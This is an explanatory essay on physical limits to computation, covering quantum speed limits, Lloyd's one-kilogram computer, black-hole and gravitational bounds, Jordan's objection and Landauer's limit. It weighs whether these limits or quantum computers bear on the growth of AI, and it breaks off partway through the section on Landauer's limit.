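# Physical limits on computing, quantum computers, and the growth of artificial intelligence

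## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A computer's parts take up space, use energy and give off heat, and no signal between them can travel faster than light, so physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store. A quantum computer holds information in the quantum states of systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. It can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer, but it is subject to the same physics. These limits matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because its progress has relied heavily on ever larger amounts of computing.

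People have drawn two strong conclusions from these facts. One is that physics limits computing and so must stop AI from growing. The other is that quantum computers will remove that limit.

Physical limits on computing would halt the growth of AI only if computing kept growing until it reached them and AI stopped improving once computing stopped growing. Writers who take the limits seriously often claim less than this. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, holds that physical laws will limit any thinking machine, including a quantum one, but that these limits probably lie well above those on the human brain. He doubts that there will be a "technological singularity", the supposed point at which a machine clever enough to redesign itself starts to improve exponentially fast. He still expected, in 2016, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 30 or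 40 years. People who believe in the singularity also accept that there are limits. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes them as expecting each generation of AI to build a smarter one until it reaches the fundamental physical limits on intelligence, whatever those are. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far away the limits are and what happens before AI reaches them.

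In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) writes that most of the mathematical limits on computing are problems only for present models of computation, and that switching to quantum computing, among other things, avoids them. The same paper quotes his earlier view that no future hardware, including quantum hardware, will overcome the physical limits. The two statements are consistent because mathematical and physical limits are different, but their consistency doesn't show that the statement about mathematical limits is true.

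A more recent version comes from Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*. They observe that AI is limited by the cost and energy use of its chips, and ask whether quantum hardware can "ensure the continued progress of AI". They answer that it seems so, mainly because a quantum computer could store and process vast amounts of training data compactly, though they concede that the large-scale memory this requires is still an aspiration. Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so they know the subject well and also have a stake in it.

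### Where the link came from

Forecasts of machine intelligence based on hardware rest on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used a version of it for processor speed to estimate when human-level AI could arrive. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated 10^14 by scaling up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure from there takes about six doublings, or six years if speed doubles every twelve months and nine if it doubles every eighteen. Bostrom's earliest dates for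 sufficient hardware therefore ran from 2004 to 2008.

Bostrom mentions quantum computing only in a note, where he remarks that in the longer term one should also consider molecular nanotechnology and "maybe quantum computing". His main text mentions quantum transistors, but these are components for faster or more efficient circuits and have little to do with quantum computers. The note gives little basis for crediting this paper with the idea that quantum computers will drive AI to superintelligence.

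The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) made the broader case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that it had kept rising through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and the integrated circuits of Moore's law. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and a new one takes over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to expire by 2019 and favoured three-dimensional circuits as its successor. Quantum computing comes last in his list of further candidates, after optical, crystalline and DNA computing. This track record gives some reason to expect a successor to the silicon chip, but much less reason to expect that any particular candidate will be suitable for AI.

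Neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom thought hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it necessary but not sufficient. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had followed.

### Units for ordinary computing

A bit is a quantity with two possible values, 0 and 1. A gate changes one or two bits by a fixed rule. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0; AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An operation is one step of this kind.

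AI engineers count in a larger unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, such as 3.1 × 0.25. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) measures energy efficiency. A single FLOP can take hundreds or thousands of gates, depending on how many digits the numbers have. This difference matters whenever someone compares a physical limit on elementary operations with a chip's rating in FLOP/s.

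Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model, that is, to adjust its numerical weights until it performs well. If each round of adjustment takes 10^15 FLOP and training runs for a million rounds, the training compute is 10^21 FLOP. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s finishes in a million seconds, about twelve days. A machine ten times slower takes nearly four months, but the training compute is the same.

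Suppose somebody finds a training method that reaches the same performance with a quarter of the operations. The old budget of 10^21 FLOP now does what used to take 4 × 10^21. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, has gone up fourfold without any new chips. A limit on hardware therefore does not necessarily limit effective compute.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Bostrom's and Moravec's figures for the brain, 10^17 and 10^14, differ by three orders of magnitude. Headroom is the number of orders of magnitude between what hardware or software does now and a stated limit. For example, a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would have five orders of magnitude of headroom under a limit of 10^20.

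### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit is a system with two distinguishable states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, that can also be in a weighted combination of them:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Physicists call the combination a superposition and the weights a and b amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the result is 0 in 36% of trials and 1 in 64%. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, so further measurements of it can't recover the original values of a and b.

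So far this looks like a biased coin under a cup. The difference shows up with quantum gates, which change amplitudes. One common gate, the Hadamard gate, acts like this:

|0⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
|1⟩ → (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Applying a Hadamard gate once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice, without measuring in between, gives two routes to |1⟩, with amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to |0⟩ each have amplitude +1/2 and add up to 1, so the result is always 0. A second toss of a fair coin cannot undo the first in this way. This cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes is called interference, and the useful quantum algorithms depend on it.

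Entanglement involves at least two qubits. If both start in |0⟩, applying the Hadamard gate to the first and then a gate that flips the second whenever the first is 1 puts the pair in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring either qubit gives a random result, but the two results always agree. No pair of separate qubit states can produce this. If the first qubit were in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the second in c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, the amplitudes of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩ would be ac, ad, bc and bd. The entangled state needs ad and bc to be zero and ac and bd to be nonzero, which is impossible because ad is zero only if a or d is zero, and then ac or bd is zero too.

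### Why n qubits do not do the work of 2^n computers

Three qubits have eight possible readings, from 000 to 111, and their joint state has an amplitude for each. In general, describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 numbers, and each additional qubit doubles the count. A single gate can change all the amplitudes at once, which is why people often say that a quantum computer tries every answer in parallel, like 2^n ordinary computers side by side.

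Correct predictions require the amplitudes, and in that sense they are real, but nobody can read them out. If ten qubits are in an equal superposition of all 1,024 inputs, and the machine tests every input against a condition that only one meets, the resulting state contains an amplitude for each input together with its test result. A measurement returns one input at random, with its result. The chance of getting the right one is 1 in 1,024, the same as when an ordinary computer guesses an input and tests it once. Repeating the process gives another random draw. Ten tossed coins also need 1,024 probabilities to describe them, and no one takes this to mean that the coins are doing 1,024 computations.

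Coins lack interference. A quantum algorithm gains an advantage when it can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up before the measurement, which is possible only if the problem has structure to exploit. Factoring large numbers has such structure. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer. The classical estimate assumes that no fast method exists, and about fifty years of failure to find one is good evidence for this but doesn't prove it.

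Their essay also contains both parts of the correct account. It describes n qubits as representing 2^n values that one step can update together, but says that only a polynomial number of bits (one that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n or n²) can go in or come out. Readers who remember only the first part mistakenly picture 2^n computers.

### Resource limits and complexity limits

A resource limit is a limit that physics sets on operations, memory, heat or signal speed for a given amount of energy, mass or volume. For example, a signal between two chips on opposite sides of a building can't travel faster than light. Better software can reduce the number of messages the chips send, but it can't shorten the delay that light speed imposes on each one.

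A complexity limit is a mathematical limit on how few steps any computer of a given kind can take to solve a problem. Suppose the best possible method for some puzzle takes 2^n steps for a puzzle of size n. A computer a thousand times faster can then solve puzzles of only about size n + 10 in the same time. This is why Walsh says that even exponential improvements in hardware are no match for computational complexity. For some problems, no method solves every case in any number of steps. The standard example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

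How much complexity limits matter for AI is less clear than this suggests. They mostly describe the worst case, and, as Walsh himself points out, much of AI consists of rules of thumb that do well on the cases people care about, though he thinks there are limits to how good these can be too. Yampolskiy seems right to answer that an AI could count as superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Many of the supposed limits are also unproven conjectures.

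A quantum computer faces both resource limits and complexity limits. It consists of matter and runs on energy, so resource limits apply to it directly. Its complexity limits differ from those of an ordinary computer, and for factoring the difference appears to be enormous. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, given enough time and memory, so a quantum computer can't solve a problem that no ordinary computer can solve at all. Yampolskiy's remark about switching paradigms is therefore true of some problems but not in general. Spiropulu and Neven end with the more careful argument that information has to take the form of some arrangement of matter, so physics determines which operations are possible, and that the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations physics allows. Even if all of this is right, it shows that quantum computers can get closer to the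 limits than other machines can, not that they can escape them.

### A ceiling and a growth rate

A ceiling is the highest level that computing can ever reach. A growth rate is how fast the level rises, and it can fall sharply even if there is no ceiling. In Bostrom's example, physics limits how much information a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold, but a civilisation could add volume by spreading through space. Since it can't travel faster than light, the volume within its reach grows at most as the cube of time. Its computing could then keep rising with no maximum, but exponential growth would have to end. At t = 10, t³ and 2^t are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024, but at t = 20 they are 8,000 and about a million.

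If each improvement to an AI is smaller than the last, the total improvement may or may not have a limit. Walsh imagines an AI that improves itself forever, each improvement half the size of the last. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never passes 2, so the system never does better than double its starting level. Yampolskiy replies with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink but whose sum eventually exceeds any number. His mathematics is right, but the series is a poor model of explosive growth because its sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. We can't tell from the series alone which of them AI resembles.

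The rate of improvement may well fall before computing reaches absolute physical limits. Bostrom accepted that Moore's law must fail sooner or later, and thought it would stop being a credible forecast long before computing reached those limits; he trusted it for about fifteen years. Kurzweil expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries, but not in this century. Yampolskiy allows that the limits may be too remote to affect how fast AI appears to improve.

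The same distinction applies to any gain a quantum computer might bring. If it cut the resources needed for every AI task by a factor of a thousand, which nobody has shown, a steadily doubling trend would use up the gain in ten doublings, then continue or stall as before. A speedup that grows with the size of the problem matters much more. Quantum computers seem to offer an exponential speedup for factoring, while Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum method for searching, only reduces N steps to about the square root of N.

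## Limits on speed and memory: Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast a given amount of matter can process information. A mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light. A system with energy E has a natural frequency of E/h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Combining the two gives a limit of mc²/h, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram.

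Cryptographers use this number to decide how long a secret key has to be. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit with one key per operation, would test about 10^75 keys a second. It would try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take more than 10^71 years.

Bremermann's argument has problems, though. He asked how much energy it takes to communicate a bit, not how much it takes to perform an operation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd also reported the criticism that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. On Lloyd's account, the relation gives the time a system with a given spread of energies needs to change into a state distinguishable from its original one, not the time it takes to measure an energy accurately.

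### The Margolus–Levitin bound

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved a limit of this second kind that depends only on average energy. It limits how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from its starting state. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. The qubit states |0⟩ and |1⟩ are orthogonal, but |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 are not, because measuring the second gives 0 half the time.

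An isolated quantum system has a set of allowed energies, E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. Count energy from the lowest, so that E₀ = 0. Any state of the system is a superposition of states with these energies, with amplitudes c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. As time passes the sizes of the amplitudes stay the same, but each one rotates in the complex plane at a rate set by its energy: after time t, the amplitude c_n has picked up a factor e^(−iE_n t/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

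S(t) = Σ |c_n|² e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

It begins at 1, and the two states are orthogonal exactly when it is 0. The question is how early that can happen.

The real part of S is the sum of |c_n|² cos(E_n t/ħ). Margolus and Levitin use an inequality that holds for every x ≥ 0:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Put x = E_n t/ħ, multiply both sides by |c_n|², and add up over all n. The |c_n|² sum to 1. The terms in x sum to Et/ħ, where E is the average energy. The sines sum to minus the imaginary part of S. The result is

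Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When the states are orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ. Since πħ is h/2, this rearranges to

t ≥ h/4E.

This is the Margolus–Levitin bound. An older bound by Mandelstam and Tamm, t ≥ h/4ΔE, has the same form but uses the spread of the energy, ΔE, in place of the average. A system can have a small average energy and an enormous spread, so the older bound alone would allow such a system to change arbitrarily fast. Under both bounds, the change must take at least the longer of the two times.

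The two sides of the inequality in the proof are equal only at x = 0 and x = π, so a system reaches the bound of h/4E only if it mixes two energies, 0 and 2E, in equal parts. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy systems and proves that a system with a nonzero probability of being in each of its possible states cannot reach the bound.

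A system that mixes two energies in this way only alternates between two states, so it can do little computation. Margolus and Levitin found that a system running through a long sequence of mutually orthogonal states needs h/2E per step, twice as long as the two-state system. At that rate, adding one joule of energy to a computer can raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Lloyd used the faster rate, 4E/h, which is right for simple gates that flip a bit, and halved it for operations that cycle through many states.

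### A 5 GHz qubit and the gates of a real machine

In a superconducting qubit with a frequency f of 5 gigahertz, the upper state |1⟩ has energy hf above |0⟩. An equal superposition of the two states has an average energy of hf/2, so the bound is h/(4 × hf/2) = 1/(2f), or 100 picoseconds.

The qubit reaches this limit exactly. Left alone, it evolves as (|0⟩ + e^(−2πift)|1⟩)/√2. After half a cycle (100 picoseconds), the factor in front of |1⟩ is −1, and the qubit is in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which is orthogonal to its initial state.

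A gate has to perform an operation that an engineer chose, which takes much longer than free rotation. IBM gives users of its cloud quantum computers less and less detail about the hardware, so Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, timed the gates by running circuits containing up to 500,000 copies of one gate, a thousand times each. They worked out the time per gate from the growth in total running time. On a processor of IBM's Heron type, a NOT gate took 32 nanoseconds. The fastest two-qubit gate they timed took 70 nanoseconds, 700 times the 100 picoseconds of the free rotation.

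A gate's speed is limited by the energy of the interaction between the control signal and the qubit, which is hundreds of times smaller than the qubit's own energy, so the hardware is not 700 times slower than physics allows. Ishida and Hasegawa used the bound to estimate this interaction energy from the gate's duration. A gate that flips a bit in 32 nanoseconds needs at least h/(4 × 32 ns), about 5.2 × 10^-27 joules, and typical drive strengths in published experiments correspond to between 3.3 × 10^-27 and 3.3 × 10^-26 joules. They conclude that the gates run near the speed limit for the energy they use. The published range covers a factor of ten and comes from superconducting qubits in general, so the gate could still be several times slower than its own limit. Engineers also can't simply strengthen the drive to make the gate faster, because short, strong pulses tend to push the qubit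 into a third energy level that is neither 0 nor 1.

*How fast can a quantum gate be?* (Nelson and Barnes, 2026) calculates the exact minimum time for any gate when the only constraint is the gap between the highest and lowest energies available while it runs. The minimum is the same for the NOT gate, the Hadamard gate, the two-qubit CNOT (which flips the second qubit if the first is 1) and the three-qubit Toffoli (which flips the third qubit if the first two are both 1). For a gap corresponding to 5 gigahertz, it is again 100 picoseconds. The IBM processor takes 1,500 nanoseconds to run a Toffoli because it has to build the gate out of smaller ones. The paper also describes a gate that differs from the CNOT only by single-qubit gates but has half its minimum time. An "operation" is therefore not a fixed physical quantity, so a factor of two in any of these limits doesn't mean much.

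### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass is available as energy, E = mc² is 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and the bound, 4E/h, is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure.

This total does not depend on the machine's design. If N gates share the energy equally, each has E/N and runs N times slower than a single gate with all of it, so together they perform the same number of operations as the single gate. Working in parallel does change which computations the machine suits.

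Memory depends on how many distinct states the machine can be in. A device with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy S is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so its maximum memory in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2.

Nobody knows how to calculate the maximum entropy of a kilogram of matter exactly, since that would take a full theory of elementary particles and gravity. Lloyd estimated it by assuming that all the matter had turned into light filling the litre. The energy of such radiation is proportional to the volume and to the fourth power of the temperature, so 9 × 10^16 joules in a litre requires a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which gives 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

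The temperature of about 10^9 kelvin follows from requiring the most memory the energy allows, because at any lower temperature, part of the energy would remain in the mass of particles. In Lloyd's words, the memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The machine would be in a definite state during a computation, and would look like hot plasma only to someone who didn't know the program. The estimate is fairly robust, since allowing for ten thousand times more kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

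To stay under control, such a machine has to discard its errors, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated how quickly a surface at that temperature could radiate erroneous bits away, and found that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even then it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He took this as a clear sign that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

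He also estimated the speed of a one-kilogram computer whose matter is not converted into energy. It would contain roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus held one bit, and the ordinary electrical forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, reading even 10^23 bits one after another would take about three thousand years.

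An Nvidia DGX H100 server has a mass of 130 kilograms, according to the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. It contains eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train most large AI models. If each GPU performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the server performs about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per kilogram. At a thousand gates per FLOP, this is 6 × 10^16 elementary operations per second per kilogram, which is 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100, which narrows the gap by at most one order of magnitude. Counting only a bare chip of, say, ten grams, without the equipment that powers and cools it, would narrow the gap by another three.

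About eleven of the 34 orders of magnitude come solely from Lloyd's assumption that all the matter is converted into energy. The server is 23 orders of magnitude below his figure for ordinary matter. That figure seems the fairer comparison, though no one has a design for a computer that would reach it either. Much of the remaining gap reflects the number of particles used per bit. Lloyd pointed out that an ordinary computer uses billions of electrons to register a single bit, for reliability and ease of manufacture.

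### Squeezing the computer, and the Bekenstein bound

In the ultimate laptop, each bit can flip about 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten-centimetre width, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. The machine is good at problems that split into many independent parts and poor at problems where each step depends on the last.

Shrinking the machine shortens the delay. Its energy stays the same, so it still performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but it has less memory because a smaller volume of hotter radiation has less entropy. Halving the width of the box cuts the memory by about 40%. The shrinking has to stop at the Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant. Any mass squeezed inside this radius becomes a black hole. For one kilogram, the radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of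 the width of a proton.

The black hole's memory follows from a bound due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. This is far above the 2 × 10^31 that Lloyd got from counting radiation, so the bound doesn't set the limit at that size. But the bound shrinks in proportion to R, and at the Schwarzschild radius it has fallen to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or just under five thousand terabytes. This equals the memory that Lloyd calculated for a one-kilogram black hole from its surface area, because black holes reach the bound.

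The table compares Lloyd's three machines. The last column shows how many times each bit can change in the time light takes to cross the machine.

| One-kilogram computer | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Changes per bit during one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10^25 | 10^40 | about 3 × 10^5 |
| One litre of radiation | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 | about 10^10 |
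| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | about 0.2 |

So the black hole has nearly fifteen orders of magnitude less memory than the litre of radiation, but every bit can in effect communicate with every other bit in the time one operation takes.

It is doubtful that a black hole could compute anything for a user. According to Lloyd, a one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, and the answer would have to be recovered from the radiation it gave off. He noted that there was not yet an accepted theory of how information gets out of a black hole. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, were more pessimistic. The number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only as the square. If it makes errors at a steady rate, the record of them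 soon overflows the memory. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole would have to make fewer than about one error in 10^15 operations, and a heavier one would need an even lower error rate. They say the problem appears "physically intractable". Unscrambling the radiation to read the result may be just as hard.

### Gravity and very large computers

Gravity matters for a one-kilogram computer only under extreme compression, but for a large enough machine it matters at any density. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* uses this to derive a limit that depends on size alone. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, the rate of operations is at most proportional to the energy inside the machine. That energy is at most proportional to the machine's width L, because any more would make the machine collapse into a black hole. This second step relies on the hoop conjecture, a well-supported but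 unproven rule in general relativity. The rate is therefore at most proportional to L, or to the cube root of the volume.

In Planck units, where the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant all equal 1, a machine of size L can perform at most L operations per unit of time. For a machine ten centimetres across, the limit is roughly 10^77 operations per second, ignoring the factors of order one that Hsu leaves out. To reach it, the machine would need a mass several times that of the Earth.

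Doubling a computer's width gives it eight times the volume but only doubles its maximum rate, because the largest machines have to be less dense to avoid collapse. Hsu checked this scaling by counting the independent parts of the most energetic system that doesn't collapse and multiplying by the fastest rate at which they can change. The result was again proportional to the width, as it is for black holes.

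Roberts asked the same question about real hardware: how many GPUs would form a black hole if someone piled them together? His answer is about 10^37, and he uses it to argue that no AI can have unlimited computing power. The sum is easy to redo. His server has a volume of 0.15 cubic metres, so its density is 130/0.15, about 870 kilograms per cubic metre, a little less than water. A ball of density ρ and radius R has mass (4/3)πR³ρ. Setting R equal to the Schwarzschild radius for that mass gives

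R = √(3c² / 8πGρ) ≈ 4.3 × 10^11 metres,

nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The mass is 2.9 × 10^38 kilograms, or about 150 million Suns. Dividing by 130 kilograms a server and multiplying by eight gives 1.8 × 10^37 GPUs, in agreement with Roberts.

The calculation assumes that the servers keep their shape, but they would be crushed. The pressure at the centre of a uniform ball is (2π/3)Gρ²R². For a ball of servers 1,000 kilometres in radius, which contains only about 2 × 10^20 GPUs, this is about a thousand atmospheres, far more than metal boxes with plenty of air in them can withstand. The pile gets denser as it grows, so it becomes a black hole with far fewer GPUs than the constant-density formula predicts. Cold matter of any kind collapses under its own gravity once its mass exceeds two or three Suns, which is about 3 × 10^29 GPUs. Nuclear fusion might delay the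 collapse. Roberts's figure is therefore too high for a real pile by a factor of tens of millions. This hardly affects his argument, since he compares the figure with the ten thousand or so GPUs that trained GPT-4.

The pile also shows how far apart these limits are. At the rates assumed above, its 1.8 × 10^37 GPUs perform about 2 × 10^55 elementary operations per second. Under Lloyd's formula, a machine of about 30 tonnes could do the same.

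### Jordan's objection

Margolus and Levitin proved a limit on how many orthogonal states a system can pass through in a given time. Deriving a limit on computing from this result requires assuming that each operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) argues that this assumption is false and describes a machine that violates it.

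He admits that the premise looks plausible. Each gate brings an ordinary computer to an orthogonal state, and typically brings a quantum computer close to one. It would be surprising if a machine could perform a million gates in less than a million times the minimum time for flipping one bit. Timing also seems to be a problem. A system with a small spread of energy can't do anything at a sharply defined moment, so one would expect gates in quick succession to get out of order and ruin the calculation.

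Jordan's machine consists of a set of qubits that hold the data and a row of qubits that serves as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit is 1 and the rest are 0, and the position of the 1 records how many gates the machine has applied so far. In a scheme that goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman, the forces between the qubits let the 1 hop one place forward while the next gate acts on the data, or one place back while the machine undoes the last gate. No outside controller switches anything on or off. Mathematically, the 1 behaves like a free particle moving along a line.

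A quantum particle can be spread over many positions. For a circuit of G gates, Jordan starts the clock in a wave spread over about G positions. A clock spread over the circuit itself would begin with some of the gates already done, so he adds a long run of gates that do nothing at each end of the circuit. The wave begins entirely within the first run, where the data are still the unchanged input. When it has moved into the last run, the data are the finished output, wherever in that run a measurement finds the clock.

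The wave reaches an orthogonal state only when it has moved by about its own width. Since its width is comparable to the length of the circuit, the machine passes through about three orthogonal states in the whole computation, whether G is a thousand or a billion. A broad wave also has very little energy. Its average energy and its energy spread both fall as 1/G², while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. In other words, all G gates together take roughly as long as the theorem requires for flipping a single bit with the same energy. (Jordan quotes the Margolus–Levitin bound as h/2E, twice the value in the original proof, but a factor of two can't matter to a ratio that grows for ever.)

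The timing problem also disappears. The time when any particular gate acts is extremely uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so gate 5 always acts after gate 4.

Jordan works out one case in detail, with 2G idle gates at each end. The wave broadens as it travels, and a measurement has at least an 88% chance of finding the computation complete. He gives a second version in which the wave keeps its shape and the machine runs at a constant speed while the energy spread shrinks as 1/G. Its average energy isn't close to the minimum, so this version is mainly a counterexample to limits based on energy spread. Neither version needs long-range forces. Jordan shows how to lay the qubits out on a flat surface so that each force involves at most four nearby qubits, though this layout needs many extra qubits.

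Jordan thinks it unlikely that the universe permits an arbitrarily fast computer, and his machines don't show how to build one. If the forces have fixed strength, the machines need less and less energy but don't get faster. For the speed to grow at fixed energy, the individual forces would have to grow in proportion to G or G². Jordan leaves open whether any design could reach unlimited speed with both energy and forces bounded, and whether such a machine could be protected against noise. The question of noise is a serious gap, because the computer has to keep a wave coherent over the entire length of its program.

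Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, challenges the same premise with a much simpler machine. The limit applies to computers that store information in fully distinguishable (orthogonal) states, but a qubit can also process information in non-orthogonal states. He gives an elementary problem that one qubit can solve faster than the limit allows for classical hardware.

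Other physicists seem to have accepted the objection where they have discussed it. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) treats it as correct and repeats Jordan's conclusion that a realistic bound needs further assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can transmit it. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026), which cites Jordan, extends the theorem from states to measurable quantities, using the average energy to limit how much the expected result of a measurement can change. Reilly and Lloyd don't mention Jordan and still present 4E/h as the maximum number of logical operations per second for any physical system, which, as a general theorem about computing, goes further than the proof.

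The Margolus–Levitin bound itself still holds. It limits how many distinguishable states any machine, including Jordan's, can pass through per second, and therefore how often the machine can produce a new result that someone could reliably tell from the last. A conventional chip moves to a distinguishable state with every gate, so the bound and Lloyd's figure apply to it in full. Limits on memory such as Bekenstein's don't depend on the disputed premise, but Hsu's limit does, because he uses the Margolus–Levitin bound to convert energy into operations.

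Jordan suggests that a limit on the rate of operations could be recovered from the speed of light and the density of qubits, since a gate on two qubits can't finish before a signal has passed between them. He warns against taking the density from the Bekenstein bound, because it isn't clear that distance between qubits keeps its ordinary meaning at that scale. Ordinary matter avoids that difficulty. If each of the 10^25 atoms in Lloyd's litre holds one qubit, neighbours are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light crosses the gap in 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. If every qubit takes part in a gate with a neighbour as often as this permits, the machine performs about 3 × 10^42 operations per second, however little energy each one needs. That rate is a few hundred times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter and about eight orders of magnitude below that of his ultimate laptop.

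## The heat of erasing information: Landauer's limit and today's chips

Lloyd's limits depend on the energy a computer contains, but the energy it uses becomes a problem much sooner. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip turns into heat, which has to be removed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that some of this heat is unavoidable and that it comes from discarding information, not from computing itself.

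### The entropy of one bit

A memory can be modeled as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. If both are equally likely, the memory has two possible states, so the formula Lloyd used, k ln W, gives an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting the memory to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state, so the entropy falls to k ln 1, which is zero.

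By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased.

The same reasoning covers any operation whose output doesn't determine its input. A NOT gate loses nothing, since flipping the output gives back the input. An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If the inputs are random, two bits go in, but the output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 of a bit. An AND gate that keeps no copy of its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits on average each time it runs.

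### A bead in water

The heat from one erasure is far too small for a thermometer to measure, and nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe the first test in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), and they and others had published its main result in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam created the two wells by jumping between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second.

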